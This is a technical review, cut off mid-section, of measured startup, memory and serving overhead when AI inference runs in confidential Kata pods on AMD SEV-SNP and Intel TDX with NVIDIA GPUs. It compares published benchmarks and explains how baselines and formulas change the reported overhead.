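# Measured performance overhead of AI inference in confidential Kata pods

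## Confidential Kata pods and how their overhead is measured

A confidential Kata pod is a group of software containers that runs inside its own small virtual machine (VM). The processor encrypts the VM's memory so that whoever operates the host computer cannot read it. People who serve AI models want this protection because prompts may be private and the model's weights (the billions of trained numbers that make up the model) may be very expensive to produce. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for running these pods with its GPUs, and lists as one of the main uses placing proprietary weights in a customer's data center while keeping them from the customer's administrators.

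Running inference in a confidential Kata pod lengthens startup, uses more memory and slows serving somewhat. Published overhead percentages use different baselines and are calculated in different ways, and the choice of baseline greatly affects how large the overhead appears.

### Containers, pods and confidential VMs

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it as a set of normal processes on the host. All containers on a host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel limits what each container can see and how much of the machine it can use. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *NACRE* that sharing a kernel makes containers quick to start and light on memory, because they need no virtual hardware or second operating system. Sharing also lets anyone who controls the host kernel read a container's memory, including credentials and user inputs.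 Containers of this kind, which a standard runtime such as runc sets up and starts, are called ordinary containers here.

Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many servers, groups them into pods. A pod is one or more containers that run on the same server and share a network connection. An inference pod might hold a single container with a model server, the program that loads the model's weights and answers requests.

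Kata Containers is an open-source runtime that gives each pod its own VM. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) divides it into a runtime process on the host, which takes the usual container commands and starts the VM; the VM itself, which runs a minimal Linux; and an agent inside the VM, which starts the containers. Ordinary Kata limits the damage if a program breaks out of its container, but it does not protect against the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs VMs, because its design assumes that the hypervisor is trustworthy.

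A confidential VM removes the need for that assumption. On common servers, it relies on one of two processor features, AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. With either, the hypervisor still decides when the VM runs and which physical memory it gets, but it cannot read the contents of that memory.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes three guarantees of AMD's version. The first is confidentiality. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts the VM's memory with a key that never leaves the chip's security hardware in readable form, and the processor encrypts the VM's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor. The second is integrity, because encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from swapping two pages of memory or restoring an old copy. A system-wide table records which VM owns each physical page and at what address the page belongs, and the hardware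 checks this table on memory accesses. The third is attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software the VM loaded at launch. A remote party can check the report before releasing secrets such as decryption keys. The report shows which software is running, but not whether that software has bugs.

Intel TDX provides much the same protection through a different mechanism. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) describes trusted software called the TDX module, which sits between the hypervisor and the VM and runs in its own processor mode. Each VM has its own encryption key. The module keeps a separate set of address tables for private memory and ensures that no physical page belongs to two VMs. It also relies on a marker on each small block of memory that reveals an unauthorized write at the next read.

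Neither technology guarantees availability, since the host can refuse to run the VM. Both treat most side-channel attacks (such as inferring secrets from timing) and invasive physical attacks as out of scope. Data that leaves the VM over the network or to a disk needs its own encryption, which adds overhead if the ordinary deployment doesn't encrypt that data.

A confidential Kata pod needs slightly more than a Kata VM protected by SEV-SNP or TDX. The *Design Overview* of Confidential Containers, the open-source project that combines these technologies, lists two additions: support for attestation, and downloading container images (the packaged program files) inside the VM instead of on the host. The project protects whole pods as a compromise. Protecting a whole server node would bring Kubernetes' node software inside the trusted boundary, while protecting each container separately would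 put traffic between containers in the same pod outside it.

### From scheduling to serving

In the GPU setup that Kata Containers' documentation describes, a user first submits a pod request naming a confidential runtime and a number of GPUs. Kubernetes picks a server, and the kubelet, its agent on that server, reserves the GPUs. Every GPU on the host must be in GPU confidential mode, which encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPU, and NVIDIA requires a pod that uses several GPUs to take all of those in the machine. These requirements can leave GPUs idle, which a throughput benchmark does not measure.

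Next the Kata runtime launches the VM with the GPU already attached. The host sets memory aside, the security hardware measures the initial contents, and the guest firmware and Linux kernel boot. An ordinary container skips these steps. For a VM with 8 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory on an AMD server, Misono and colleagues measured a boot time of 4.5 seconds without protection and 9.2 or 15.0 seconds with SEV-SNP, depending on the kernel version. On an Intel server, the times were 3.2 seconds without protection and 15.9 with TDX. Under the newer SEV-SNP kernel, boot time rose from 10.3 seconds with 8 GB of memory to 30.8 with 256 GB, largely because the host separated the guest's entire memory from its own before launch. Inference pods tend to need a lot of memory, so this would slow their startup. But these tests used a general-purpose Linux without Kata or a GPU, and Kata's stripped-down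 guest may boot faster.

The VM also uses memory that an ordinary container would not need. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) puts the guest kernel, supporting software and attestation agent at about 2 GB per pod. That matters little for one large model server, but a hundred small pods would need about 200 GB. A program's first access to any region of memory is also slower, because the guest has to accept each page before using it.

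Once Linux is up, a small startup program finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's drivers, waits for them to initialize and starts the Kata agent. Ordinary GPU containers normally share drivers that are already running on the host, so loading them is also work that each confidential pod has to repeat.

Attestation comes next in a typical setup. An agent in the guest collects signed evidence about the VM and the GPU and sends it to a key service, which checks it and releases the secrets. The GPU then becomes ready for use. Attestation takes some computation and several trips over the network, and it makes startup depend on outside services. If the image registry requires a password, attestation comes earlier, because the guest must attest before it can download anything. The Kata Containers documentation also includes a test pod that uses a startup option to make the GPU ready without attestation, so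 a startup time means little unless whoever measured it says whether the pod attested.

The guest then pulls the container image. A host that runs ordinary containers can start a new pod from a cached copy, but a fresh confidential VM begins empty and has to download and unpack the image itself. Images for model servers are large enough for this to cause failures. Kata Containers advises operators to raise the kubelet's default timeout of two minutes, and NVIDIA's configurations allow a container 1,200 seconds to start, though these limits are little guide to how long a typical pull takes. Pulling the image in the guest is a design choice. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system in which the host downloads the image and the guest checks its integrity as it reads. This permits caching but lets the host read the image.

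Once the container is running, the model server loads the weights. If the owner has encrypted them, the VM fetches them, decrypts them in its private memory and copies them to the GPU. The copy must pass through a bounce buffer, a region of memory shared with the host, because the GPU cannot access the VM's private memory directly. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 GB of weights, so a slower transfer can noticeably delay every start.

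Finally, the pod serves requests, with prompts and answers crossing a virtual network device. For each batch of work, the processor sends the GPU encrypted commands and small amounts of encrypted data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) identifies these transfers and the added delay in launching GPU work as the main sources of overhead on NVIDIA's H100, which does not encrypt its on-board memory.

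A pod incurs startup overhead once and serving overhead for as long as it runs. Five extra minutes of startup would be about 0.3% of a pod's lifetime if it runs for a day, and a sixth if it runs for half an hour. A single percentage that combines startup and serving overhead is therefore valid only for one assumed lifetime.

### The order of baselines

Between an ordinary container and a fully protected GPU pod there are several intermediate setups, and a benchmark can start from any of them:

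1. An ordinary container on bare metal, meaning directly on the physical server.
2. An ordinary VM, which adds virtual devices and a second layer of memory address translation.
3. An ordinary Kata pod, which adds Kata's agent, its own guest system and a VM for every pod.
4. A confidential Kata pod, which adds memory encryption, integrity checks, bounce buffers, attestation and image pulls in the guest.
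5. A confidential Kata pod with GPU confidential mode, which adds encrypted traffic to and from the GPU.

The losses in this list compound. If one step reduces throughput by 4% and a later step reduces what remains by 10%, the total loss is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6%.

Most GPU studies compare an ordinary VM with a confidential VM, so their results leave out the virtualization overhead that both share. Chrapek and colleagues measured that overhead in a test without GPUs, serving Llama 2 models on one Intel processor. The ordinary VM had an overhead of 1.82–5.38% over bare metal. TDX added 3.02–7.01% over the ordinary VM, for a total of 5.51–10.68% over bare metal. Comparing only the two VMs would have missed roughly a third to a half of the total. The share could well be smaller when a GPU does most of the computation, but Chrapek and colleagues could not check this because they rented their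 H100 machines from Microsoft's cloud and had no access to bare metal.

Readers can't reliably tell from the label which baseline a study used. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) use "native" in *EnclaveX* for both an ordinary VM with the GPU in its normal mode and a TDX VM that lacks only their own software.

Whether the omitted virtualization overhead matters depends on the operator. Many Kubernetes clusters run on rented VMs, so their ordinary containers already incur this overhead. Comparing two VMs is close to the right comparison for their operators, but someone who runs containers on bare metal would be adding virtualization. Confidential VMs generally cannot start inside other VMs, and NVIDIA's design must run directly on the host. For people without bare metal, Confidential Containers offers a "peer pod", for which the software asks the cloud provider to start a separate confidential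 VM next to the rented node.

NVIDIA's setup also makes the fourth baseline hard to observe with a GPU. The confidential runtimes do not work when GPU confidential mode is off, and the ordinary Kata GPU runtime does not work when it is on. A pod benchmark would therefore go straight from the third setup to the fifth, and could not separate the loss due to the processor's protection from the loss due to the GPU's. The benchmark would still be useful, and it is feasible because an operator can switch a node between the modes by changing a label. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the same model server in an ordinary container and in a confidential Kata pod with a GPU.

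### Throughput loss and extra capacity

Let N be the throughput without protection and C the throughput with it. There are two reasonable ways to express the difference:

- Throughput loss: L = (N − C)/N
- Extra capacity: E = (N − C)/C = L/(1 − L)

The first is the share of output that a machine loses. The second is the additional hardware needed to recover that output, assuming the work divides evenly among machines. The last equality follows from substituting C = N(1 − L).

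*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports 1,458.65 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in normal mode (N) and 1,239.26 in confidential mode (C). Dividing the difference of 219.39 by N gives a throughput loss of 15.0%, and dividing it by C gives 17.7% extra capacity needed. An operator who needed 100 GPUs in normal mode would therefore need 118 in confidential mode, not 115.

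Papers report either number as "overhead". Wang and colleagues state that they divide by the confidential figure, yet in their abstract they describe the result as a throughput drop of 17.7%, when the actual drop is 15.0%. Misono and colleagues divide by the unprotected figure. In one of their network tests on the AMD server, throughput fell from 90.77 to 71.88 gigabits per second, which they call a 21% overhead. The other formula would give 26%. The difference between the formulas is small for small losses but grows quickly. Making up for a 5% loss takes 5.3% more capacity, while a 20% loss takes 25% more and a 50% loss takes twice the capacity.

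### What serving benchmarks record

A language model processes the prompt first and then generates its answer token by token. Time to first token is the delay between a request's arrival and the first generated token, including any wait in a queue. Time per output token is the average time to generate each token after the first; some papers call it inter-token latency. For an answer of n tokens, total request latency is roughly the time to first token plus (n − 1) times the time per output token.

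The same percentage overhead can add very different amounts of time depending on whether it affects time to first token or time per output token. Suppose the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each of the next 199 takes 20 milliseconds, for a total of about 4.3 seconds. A 20% increase in time to first token adds 0.06 seconds, while a 20% increase in time per output token adds about 0.8 seconds. With long prompts and one-word answers, time to first token would make up most of the total instead.

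Throughput can mean the tokens per second that one user receives or the total across all users. Processing many requests together in a batch usually raises the total but slows each user down, so a throughput loss should be reported with the batch size or load. The measured loss also depends on how the tester generates load. One method sends requests at a fixed rate. If both servers can keep up with that rate, they complete the same number of requests per second, and the overhead of protection appears only as higher latency. The other method, a closed loop, keeps a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finishes. With 32 requests in progress and a latency of 4 seconds, a server completes 8 requests per second. If protection raises latency to 5 seconds, it completes 6.4. Latency has risen by 25% but throughput has fallen by 20%, which is the same difference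 as between E and L.

The published measurements cover different parts of the overhead added in moving from an ordinary container to a protected GPU pod. Startup experiments test confidential pods directly, but mostly without GPUs. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes such experiments, which include the overhead of creating and attesting each VM, from its own tests of confidential VMs that are already running. Controlled processor tests, like those of Misono and colleagues, help identify causes by isolating memory, network or disk, but they compare VMs without Kata. Microbenchmarks of GPU traffic likewise isolate the encrypted link. Serving benchmarks come closest to measuring the speed that matters to operators, but nearly all of them compare two VMs. The few reports from confidential pods with GPUs include Kata itself, but generally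 lack a matching ordinary container for comparison.

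## Startup experiments on pods without GPUs

Most measurements of how long confidential pods take to start come from research on serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's short programs, called functions, on request. A call has a cold start if the provider must create a new container or VM for it, and a warm start if one is already waiting. *Serverless Functions Made Confidential and Efficient with Split Containers* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that half of real-world functions run for less than a second, so a cold start of several seconds can take longer than the work itself. These experiments did not use GPUs, but a confidential pod that holds a model server must go through much the same steps before it can load a GPU driver.

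### Times for a single start

The table below lists times for starting one confidential VM or pod, which range from a third of a second to 17 seconds. *Serverless confidential containers* (Segarra, Feldman-Fitzthum and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest time, measured with Knative, a system for serverless functions on Kubernetes, running on top of Confidential Containers. *Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026) timed only the boot of a VM, as did Shi and colleagues. Much of the variation comes from differences in when each timer started and stopped.

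| Source | Platform | What the timer covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segarra and colleagues | Knative on Confidential Containers | Start of one function from an encrypted image, with attestation | Up to 17 s |
| *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* | Kata pod on Intel TDX | From the request to create the pod until its container was ready, with the image already cached | 8.85 s |
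| Sabanic and colleagues | Linux VM on AMD SEV-SNP | VM boot | 8.3 s |
| Shi and colleagues | Kata's default VM on AMD SEV | VM boot | 6.3 s |
| Shi and colleagues | VM on Intel TDX | VM launch | 1.8 s |
| Shi and colleagues | Trimmed Kata VM on AMD SEV | VM boot | 0.33 s |

(SEV is AMD's name for the whole family of features, of which SEV-SNP is the latest version.)

Attestation probably accounts for little of the 17 seconds. In the dstack experiments, producing a signed report on a TDX server took about 24 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the verifier. *SEVeriFast* (Holmes, Waterman and Williams, 2024) measured about 200 milliseconds on an AMD machine for the whole exchange with a local server, which checked the report and returned a secret. A distant or busy key service would take longer. Still, downloading, decrypting and unpacking the image seem more likely to explain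 most of the time beyond the VM's boot.

The 8.85-second result warrants some caution. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* promotes a rival design, dstack-capsule, in which many pods share one confidential VM. Pods started in 6.25 seconds with dstack-capsule, so the Kata pod took 42% longer. Both figures are averages of only five runs, using a container that does nothing once it starts. The paper also describes the processors as Ice Lake, an Intel server generation that predates general TDX support, so its hardware description probably contains an error.

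The 6.25 seconds is longer than an ordinary container would take because it includes dstack-capsule's own security checks. The developers estimate that these checks add 3 to 4 seconds to the creation of a bare container. They mention a figure of about 2.5 seconds for systems that skip the checks, but they did not measure it themselves. The Kata pod would take about three and a half times that long.

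Sabanic and colleagues give a better idea of how much startup time Kata's stripped-down guest saves. In their tests, an ordinary Kata container started in 1.4 seconds, while an ordinary VM with a general-purpose Linux took 3.7. The confidential VM that took 8.3 seconds also ran the general-purpose Linux, so a confidential Kata pod on the same machine would probably have booted faster. The median time for a complete function call from a cold start was 1.93 seconds in ordinary Kata, 7.5 in an ordinary VM and 21.25 in a confidential VM.

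The guest and its settings can affect startup time more than the choice of processor feature. Shi and colleagues launched a TDX VM in 1.8 seconds, while Misono and colleagues' TDX VM, which had 64 GB of memory and ran a general-purpose Linux, took 15.9 seconds.

### Measurement and firmware

Part of the added boot time comes from how the hardware verifiably records the software a VM starts with. On AMD servers, the Platform Security Processor, a small, low-powered core on the same chip as the main processor, does this. The hypervisor first has it create an encryption key for the new VM. The security processor then hashes each piece of code or data the VM needs at startup, adds the hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) to a running launch measurement, and encrypts the piece with the VM's key. A final command closes the launch, after which the hypervisor cannot add anything more. The VM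 later requests an attestation report containing this measurement, which the VM's owner compares with the expected value.

The time needed to hash and encrypt a VM's initial memory contents is proportional to their size. Holmes and colleagues measured this on an AMD EPYC 7313P server, using SEV-SNP VMs with one virtual processor and 256 MB of memory each. A 1 MB firmware image took 257 milliseconds and an uncompressed 23 MB Linux kernel took 5.65 seconds, which is roughly a quarter of a second per megabyte in both cases. Without SEV, the same machine could boot an entire small VM in about 40 milliseconds.

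A technique called measured direct boot avoids most of this. The hypervisor hashes the kernel and the other startup files, and the security processor measures only the hashes and the small program that will check them. Once the VM is running, that program copies the files into encrypted memory, hashes them again on the much faster main processor and compares the results. If the host replaces the kernel, the hashes will not match. If it also replaces the hashes or the checking program, the launch measurement changes, and the owner can detect this in the attestation report.

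Excluding the kernel, firmware took up most of the startup time that Holmes and colleagues tried to eliminate. Confidential VMs commonly start with OVMF, an open-source equivalent of the firmware that starts a PC. OVMF took about 3.2 seconds to run, compared with 0.29 seconds for the security processor's hashing and encryption. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Kata's default VM, where one stage, apparently OVMF, took 4.9 of the 6.3 seconds.

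OVMF supports many kinds of virtual hardware and includes its own command shell, but a small VM needs neither. Holmes and colleagues replaced it with a 13 KB program that only prepares encrypted memory, checks the startup files and loads the kernel. They also compressed the kernel, since decompressing it took less time than copying and hashing the larger version. The time the security processor spent on hashing and encryption fell to about 8 milliseconds, and the work that had taken OVMF over 3 seconds took 20–33 milliseconds. Including attestation, total startup time fell by 86–94%, depending on the kernel.

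Their VM still took about four times as long to boot as the same small VM without SEV. Linux itself took 2.3 times as long to start, which they attribute to slower exchanges with the hypervisor and the ownership checks on memory writes. Better firmware would not remove these delays, because they come from the protection itself.

Researchers disagree about how much of the time OVMF takes is unavoidable. In *Is OVMF too slow for Serverless Confidential Computing?*, a talk at the Linux virtualization conference KVM Forum, Feldman-Fitzthum (2024) argued that the firmware is "not inherently slow" when it starts confidential VMs. Feldman-Fitzthum also co-wrote the earlier Knative study and helped found Confidential Containers.

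He found that startup slowed when Kata attached a virtual random-number device. The device itself was not slow, but its presence led OVMF to do other work, and the delay came from writing boot settings to an emulated flash chip. On a newer host kernel, a pre-release of Linux 6.11, those writes were no longer slow. Preparing the VM's memory still took time, but less than he had expected. He recommended removing the random-number device from Kata and examining the emulated flash more closely.

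A useful firmware benchmark has to list the virtual devices and the kernel version as well as the processor, and it should separate delays that the hardware requires from delays caused by poor configuration. Measuring can also distort the result, because printing a progress message from the firmware may force the VM to hand control to the hypervisor, which is slow under SEV. Holmes and colleagues used a pre-release of Linux 6.1, so their figure of 3.2 seconds may well be too high for a current system. The results from Sabanic and colleagues are consistent with this. The hypervisor's setup and the guest operating system, rather than OVMF, accounted for most of the boot time in their VMs, though their confidential VM still took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary one.

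### Many starts at once

Starting several confidential pods together can take far longer than starting one. Segarra and colleagues took more than three minutes to start 16 functions concurrently, 20 times as long as without protection. That averages at least 11 seconds per function, not far below the 17 seconds a single start could take, so the starts seem to have run almost one after another.

On AMD hardware, simultaneous launches are slow partly because every launch command goes through the same single-core security processor. If each launch occupies it for *s* seconds and *n* launches arrive together, the last one cannot finish before *n* × *s* seconds, however many cores the main processor has. Shi and colleagues started 200 trimmed VMs at once and waited 28.5 seconds for all of them, or about 0.14 seconds per VM. Holmes and colleagues found that average boot time with SEV grew linearly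 with the number of simultaneous starts, reaching about 1.8 seconds at 50, but barely changed without SEV. Shi and colleagues report that launches do not queue this way on TDX machines.

The queue probably explains only a small part of the three minutes. With OVMF, Holmes and colleagues needed about 0.29 seconds of hashing and encryption per VM, or less than 5 seconds for sixteen VMs. Unless the Knative setup had much more data to measure, the rest of the delay must have another cause. Sixteen VMs could take that long if each downloads and decrypts its own copy of an image, or if they all wait for the same key service.

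The launch queue affects model servers less because each GPU machine runs few pods. A machine with eight GPUs can start at most eight single-GPU pods at once, which would occupy the security processor for about 2.3 seconds at 0.29 seconds each. Contention for images and keys is a bigger concern because pods on many machines may use the same registry and key service.

### Memory per pod

Of the three published figures for the memory that each confidential VM adds, the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* reports about 2,075 MB for an idle Kata pod on TDX, which would limit a 64 GB machine to around 30 pods. Sabanic and colleagues used about 168 GB for 500 confidential VMs that each ran an empty Python function, or 336 MB per VM. Shi and colleagues used 42.5 GB for 500 trimmed VMs, or 85 MB per VM.

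The differences in guest software explain some of this, and the amount of memory each test reserved per VM is probably another factor. Holmes and colleagues note that the host pins a confidential VM's memory during boot, so memory that the guest has been given but doesn't need may be unavailable to anything else. The 2,075 MB figure is therefore better read as the result of one configuration than as a minimum for Kata.

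Ordinary VMs use less memory partly because, when hundreds of them run the same operating system, the host can keep one copy of each identical memory page. It can't do that for confidential VMs because each one encrypts its pages with a different key, so pages with the same contents differ once encrypted. Shi and colleagues measured 25 MB for each small ordinary VM, less than a third of the confidential figure. The number of keys also sets a hard limit on how many confidential VMs a machine can run, which was 509 on the server that Sabanic and colleagues used. A machine full of large model servers would run out of GPUs long before reaching that limit.

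For inference, the VM's memory size is a greater concern than the fixed amount its operating system uses. Sabanic and colleagues measured how long an SEV-SNP guest takes to validate its memory, which it does by accepting each page before using it. Each 4 KB page took 24 microseconds, and preparing 16 GB in advance added 238 seconds to their prototype's startup. At 24 microseconds per page, 256 GB would take nearly 27 minutes.

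That forecast is unrealistic for a model server. Misono and colleagues booted a 256 GB VM in 30.8 seconds, although some of the validation may have taken place after boot. Holmes and colleagues validated 256 MB in just over 60 milliseconds, or about 1 microsecond per 4 KB page. Enabling huge pages, a Linux feature that handles memory in larger blocks, cut the total to less than 1 millisecond. If startup time rises steeply with memory size, the page configuration is worth checking before attributing the rise to encryption.

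### Sharing a confidential VM

Several research groups avoid repeated VM boots by putting many containers in one confidential VM. This could save a lot of startup time, because starting a container adds little. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* found that containers started inside a running confidential VM about as quickly as inside an ordinary VM. *Reducio* (2026) proposes giving each business customer a single confidential VM that runs a serverless platform, so that a new function needs only a new container, without loading and measuring another operating system.

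Sabanic and colleagues' system, Wallet, needs a one-time setup of about 12.4 seconds, after which a cold start takes 2.4 seconds and a warm start about 10 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues' system, CoFunc, completed functions 12 times as fast on average as a trimmed confidential Kata VM on SEV, and 44 times as fast as standard confidential Kata on TDX. The speedups ranged from almost nothing to 60 times on SEV and 215 times on TDX, presumably because startup time matters little for long-running functions. Compared with a fast ordinary container, CoFunc was 0.7–17.3% slower on SEV and 2.7–26.7% slower on TDX.

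Sharing a VM weakens the separation between containers. A program that takes over the guest kernel in a shared VM could attack its neighbors, whereas with one pod per VM it would still face the hardware barrier around the VM. The shared designs try to restore this separation in different ways. CoFunc replaces Linux inside the VM with a kernel of about 20,000 lines, on the theory that less code has fewer flaws, and leaves container management to the host. Wallet uses privilege levels built into AMD's processors to keep functions apart from each other and from the guest's Linux. dstack-capsule keeps Linux and relies on restricted user accounts and separately encrypted storage, and its developers acknowledge that a break-in could spread further than it would with one VM per pod.

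None of this helps a large model server much. If a single server takes up the whole machine, there are no other workloads to share a boot with. CoFunc would also be hard to use with a GPU, because its small kernel supports only the 74 Linux system calls that typical functions need and leaves device management outside the VM. dstack-capsule leaves GPU support to future work. Faster firmware would be easier to apply to such a server, since it keeps one pod per VM and runs an ordinary Linux kernel.

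### When startup matters to a model server

A 17-second start takes up 94% of the total time for a function that runs for one second, but only 0.02% for a model server that runs for a day. Holmes et al. and Sabanic et al. both note that long-running VMs spread the startup overhead over more time. This is the main reason their results are less alarming for steady inference than they sound.

Startup time matters when an operator uses autoscaling, which adds pods as demand rises and removes them as it falls. If a service can handle 40 requests per second and demand jumps to 50, the queue grows by 10 requests per second until a new pod is ready. If confidentiality makes that pod start 15 seconds later, the delay adds 150 requests to the queue. If the new pod raises capacity to 60 requests per second, clearing those 150 takes another 15 seconds. The effect is worst for a service that shuts down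 its last pod when idle, because the next user has to wait for the entire start.

When a system is already close to its limit, a moderately slower start can cause a much larger delay. Sabanic and colleagues simulated 100 machines handling about 4.1 million function calls over 30 minutes, based on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The median delay was 1.3 seconds with ordinary VMs and 489 seconds with confidential VMs, even though a confidential VM took only 2.2 times as long to boot. In the simulation, a slot cannot serve requests while it boots, so slower boots reduce capacity when demand is highest. Traffic to a model server changes less abruptly than this mix of 4,000 functions, so the size of the gap probably would not carry over, but slower boots would still reduce capacity when demand is highest.

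Operators can keep spare pods running to absorb sudden demand. With ordinary VMs, they can more cheaply save a started VM to disk and restore it when needed. Shi and colleagues report that neither SEV nor TDX supported this, and they doubt that restoring would be fast even with support, because the hardware would have to measure and encrypt the memory again. A spare confidential pod therefore has to stay running and hold its memory. If it has a GPU, the operator also pays for the idle GPU, which can easily cost more than any slowdown in serving.

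Some workloads can tolerate a slow startup. In *Is it time to put cold starts in the deep freeze?*, Segarra, Durev and Pietzuch examined the functions used in 35 publications and judged that over 80% were not sensitive to delay. Overnight document processing with a language model isn't either, but a chat service is. Even for chat, the extra seconds from the confidential VM are only part of the wait, because a GPU pod must also load drivers, a large image and the model's weights.

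## Controlled tests of memory encryption, network and disk speed

A confidential VM still runs somewhat slower than an ordinary one after startup. Its data passes through an encryption engine on the way to and from memory, its requests to the hypervisor take longer, and its network and disk traffic needs extra copying. Researchers have measured these effects separately, mostly on confidential VMs without Kata or a GPU. The results should largely hold for pods, which also run in confidential VMs, but they are less reliable for disk speed because Kata has its own ways of giving a container its files.

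Misono and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, on one AMD server with SEV-SNP and one Intel server with TDX. They used patched host software from 2024, before Linux fully supported either technology. Intel supplied the TDX machine and approved the results for publication. Unless stated otherwise, the losses below are relative to an ordinary VM on the same machine.

### Memory encryption and ownership checks

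The encryption engine adds a short delay whenever a program needs data that is not in the processor's caches. Misono and colleagues measured an extra 16 nanoseconds per random memory read in a confidential VM on both machines. Peak memory bandwidth fell by 0.4–9.1% under SEV-SNP and by 7.0–10.0% under TDX, depending on the mix of reads and writes. Across a standard suite of memory benchmarks, the average loss was 7.3% for SEV-SNP and 4.1% for TDX, so neither technology had consistently lower overhead.

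Checking who owns each page adds a further delay. Any VM translates memory addresses twice, first from the program's address to what the guest treats as physical memory, and then to the real location. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If a translation is missing, the processor must look it up again and, under SEV-SNP, also check the page-ownership table. The TLB stores the result of that check too, so new checks are rare for a program that stays within a small region of memory and frequent for one that jumps around a large region. *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes this effect on a database, where the same query with the same execution plan needed more processor cycles per instruction under SEV-SNP, though the amount of work barely changed.

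To measure the delay from accepting new pages, Misono and colleagues had a program allocate 32 GB of new memory. On the AMD server, this took 17.6 seconds in the ordinary VM and 28.1 seconds with SEV-SNP. On the Intel server, it took 15.2 seconds in the ordinary VM and 29.1 seconds with TDX. When they ran the program again, the guest was already using the pages, and the difference fell below 5%.

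The extra time comes to a little over 1 microsecond per 4 KB page, close to what Holmes and colleagues measured during boot. At that rate, a model server that read 140 GB of weights into fresh guest memory would take 40 seconds to a minute longer. Most of this delay is avoidable. A loader that reuses a small staging area on the way to the GPU touches far fewer new pages, and several threads can probably accept pages in parallel.

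Programs that compute on small amounts of data barely slow down. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports an average performance loss of 0.77% under SEV-SNP for a workload with almost no input or output. In *CONFBENCH* (2025), De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues found that a small neural network classified images at close to normal speed under both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Exits to the hypervisor

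A guest sometimes needs the hypervisor to do something for it, such as set a timer or put an idle virtual processor to sleep. The processor then stops running the guest and switches to the hypervisor, which is called an exit. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor reads the guest's registers to identify the request. It can't read them in a confidential VM, so for many requests the hardware interrupts the guest, and a handler in the guest kernel passes on only the information the hypervisor needs. On Intel machines, the switch to the hypervisor and the switch back also go through the TDX module.

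Misono and colleagues timed a request that the hypervisor answers immediately. On the AMD server, it took 1.1 microseconds in the ordinary VM and 3.9 with SEV-SNP. On the Intel server, it took 1.8 microseconds in the ordinary VM and 12.1 in the confidential one. When the guest called the hypervisor directly, without the initial interruption, the confidential times fell to 3.0 microseconds on AMD and 9.0 on Intel.

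Most programs exit too rarely for this to matter. Programs whose threads often wait for one another exit more, because a virtual processor with nothing to do goes to sleep and has to be woken. One example is BERT, an early language model that analyzes text instead of generating it, which Misono and colleagues ran on CPUs alone. With 8 virtual processors, its throughput barely changed under either technology. It fell by 16% under SEV-SNP with 64 virtual processors on the AMD server, and by 18% under TDX with 56 on the Intel server.

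The TDX guest made about 99,000 calls to the hypervisor per second. If each call took 10 microseconds longer than in an ordinary VM, the extra time would occupy about one of the guest's 56 virtual processors. That is less than 2% of the total, much less than the 18% loss. Most of the loss probably came from threads that sat idle because another thread woke up late. Processor use inside the guest fell from 88% in the ordinary VM to about 75%, which fits this explanation, but Misono and colleagues did not establish the root cause.

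A setting called polling avoids much of the problem. An idle virtual processor checks for new work for a while before going to sleep, so it exits less often. On the Intel server, BERT processed 21.7 examples per second in the ordinary VM and 17.5 with TDX. Letting idle processors poll for up to 1 millisecond raised the TDX figure to 20.1, and up to 10 milliseconds raised it to 21.0. When both VMs polled constantly, the loss was 4.3% for TDX and 2.3% for SEV-SNP. However, a polling processor looks busy to the host, which cannot use it for other work. This would be a real drawback on a machine with many small VMs, but much less of one for a model server that has the whole machine to itself.

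The worst result came from a scientific computing benchmark in which waiting threads went to sleep. One of its programs took 85 seconds under TDX and 16 in the ordinary VM. When waiting threads polled instead, the same program took 11.7 seconds under TDX and 11.1 in the ordinary VM. A benchmark report that omits the polling settings can therefore mislead, because the same program on the same hardware can take about 5% longer under TDX or more than five times as long.

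De Murtas and colleagues also found larger losses on operating system tasks than on computation. They used UnixBench, which tests tasks such as creating processes and copying files. The ratio of ordinary to confidential VM scores was 1.14 for TDX and 1.23 for SEV-SNP. Their first TDX results were far worse, but an update to Intel's firmware then sped up execution by as much as ten times. Early TDX benchmarks that don't state the firmware version are therefore hard to trust.

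Red Hat (2025), in *Confidential virtual machines versus VMs*, measured worst-case delays, which averages can hide, on an AMD server tuned for real-time work while another program competed for the processor. The longest delay in waking a waiting program was 49 microseconds in an ordinary VM and 62 under SEV-SNP. Each test lasted only ten minutes, although the article recommends up to seven days for high confidence. Typical inference hosts lack this tuning, so their worst delays are likely to be longer with or without SEV-SNP. The 13 microseconds added in this test are less than 0.1% of the 20 milliseconds a model might take to generate a token.

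### Running a language model on processors

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 without a GPU, which uses the processor's memory far more heavily than GPU serving does because the processor must read the model's weights from encrypted memory for every token it generates. Their main test used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128 tokens on a server with two 32-core Intel processors, though at first they used only one of them. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study.

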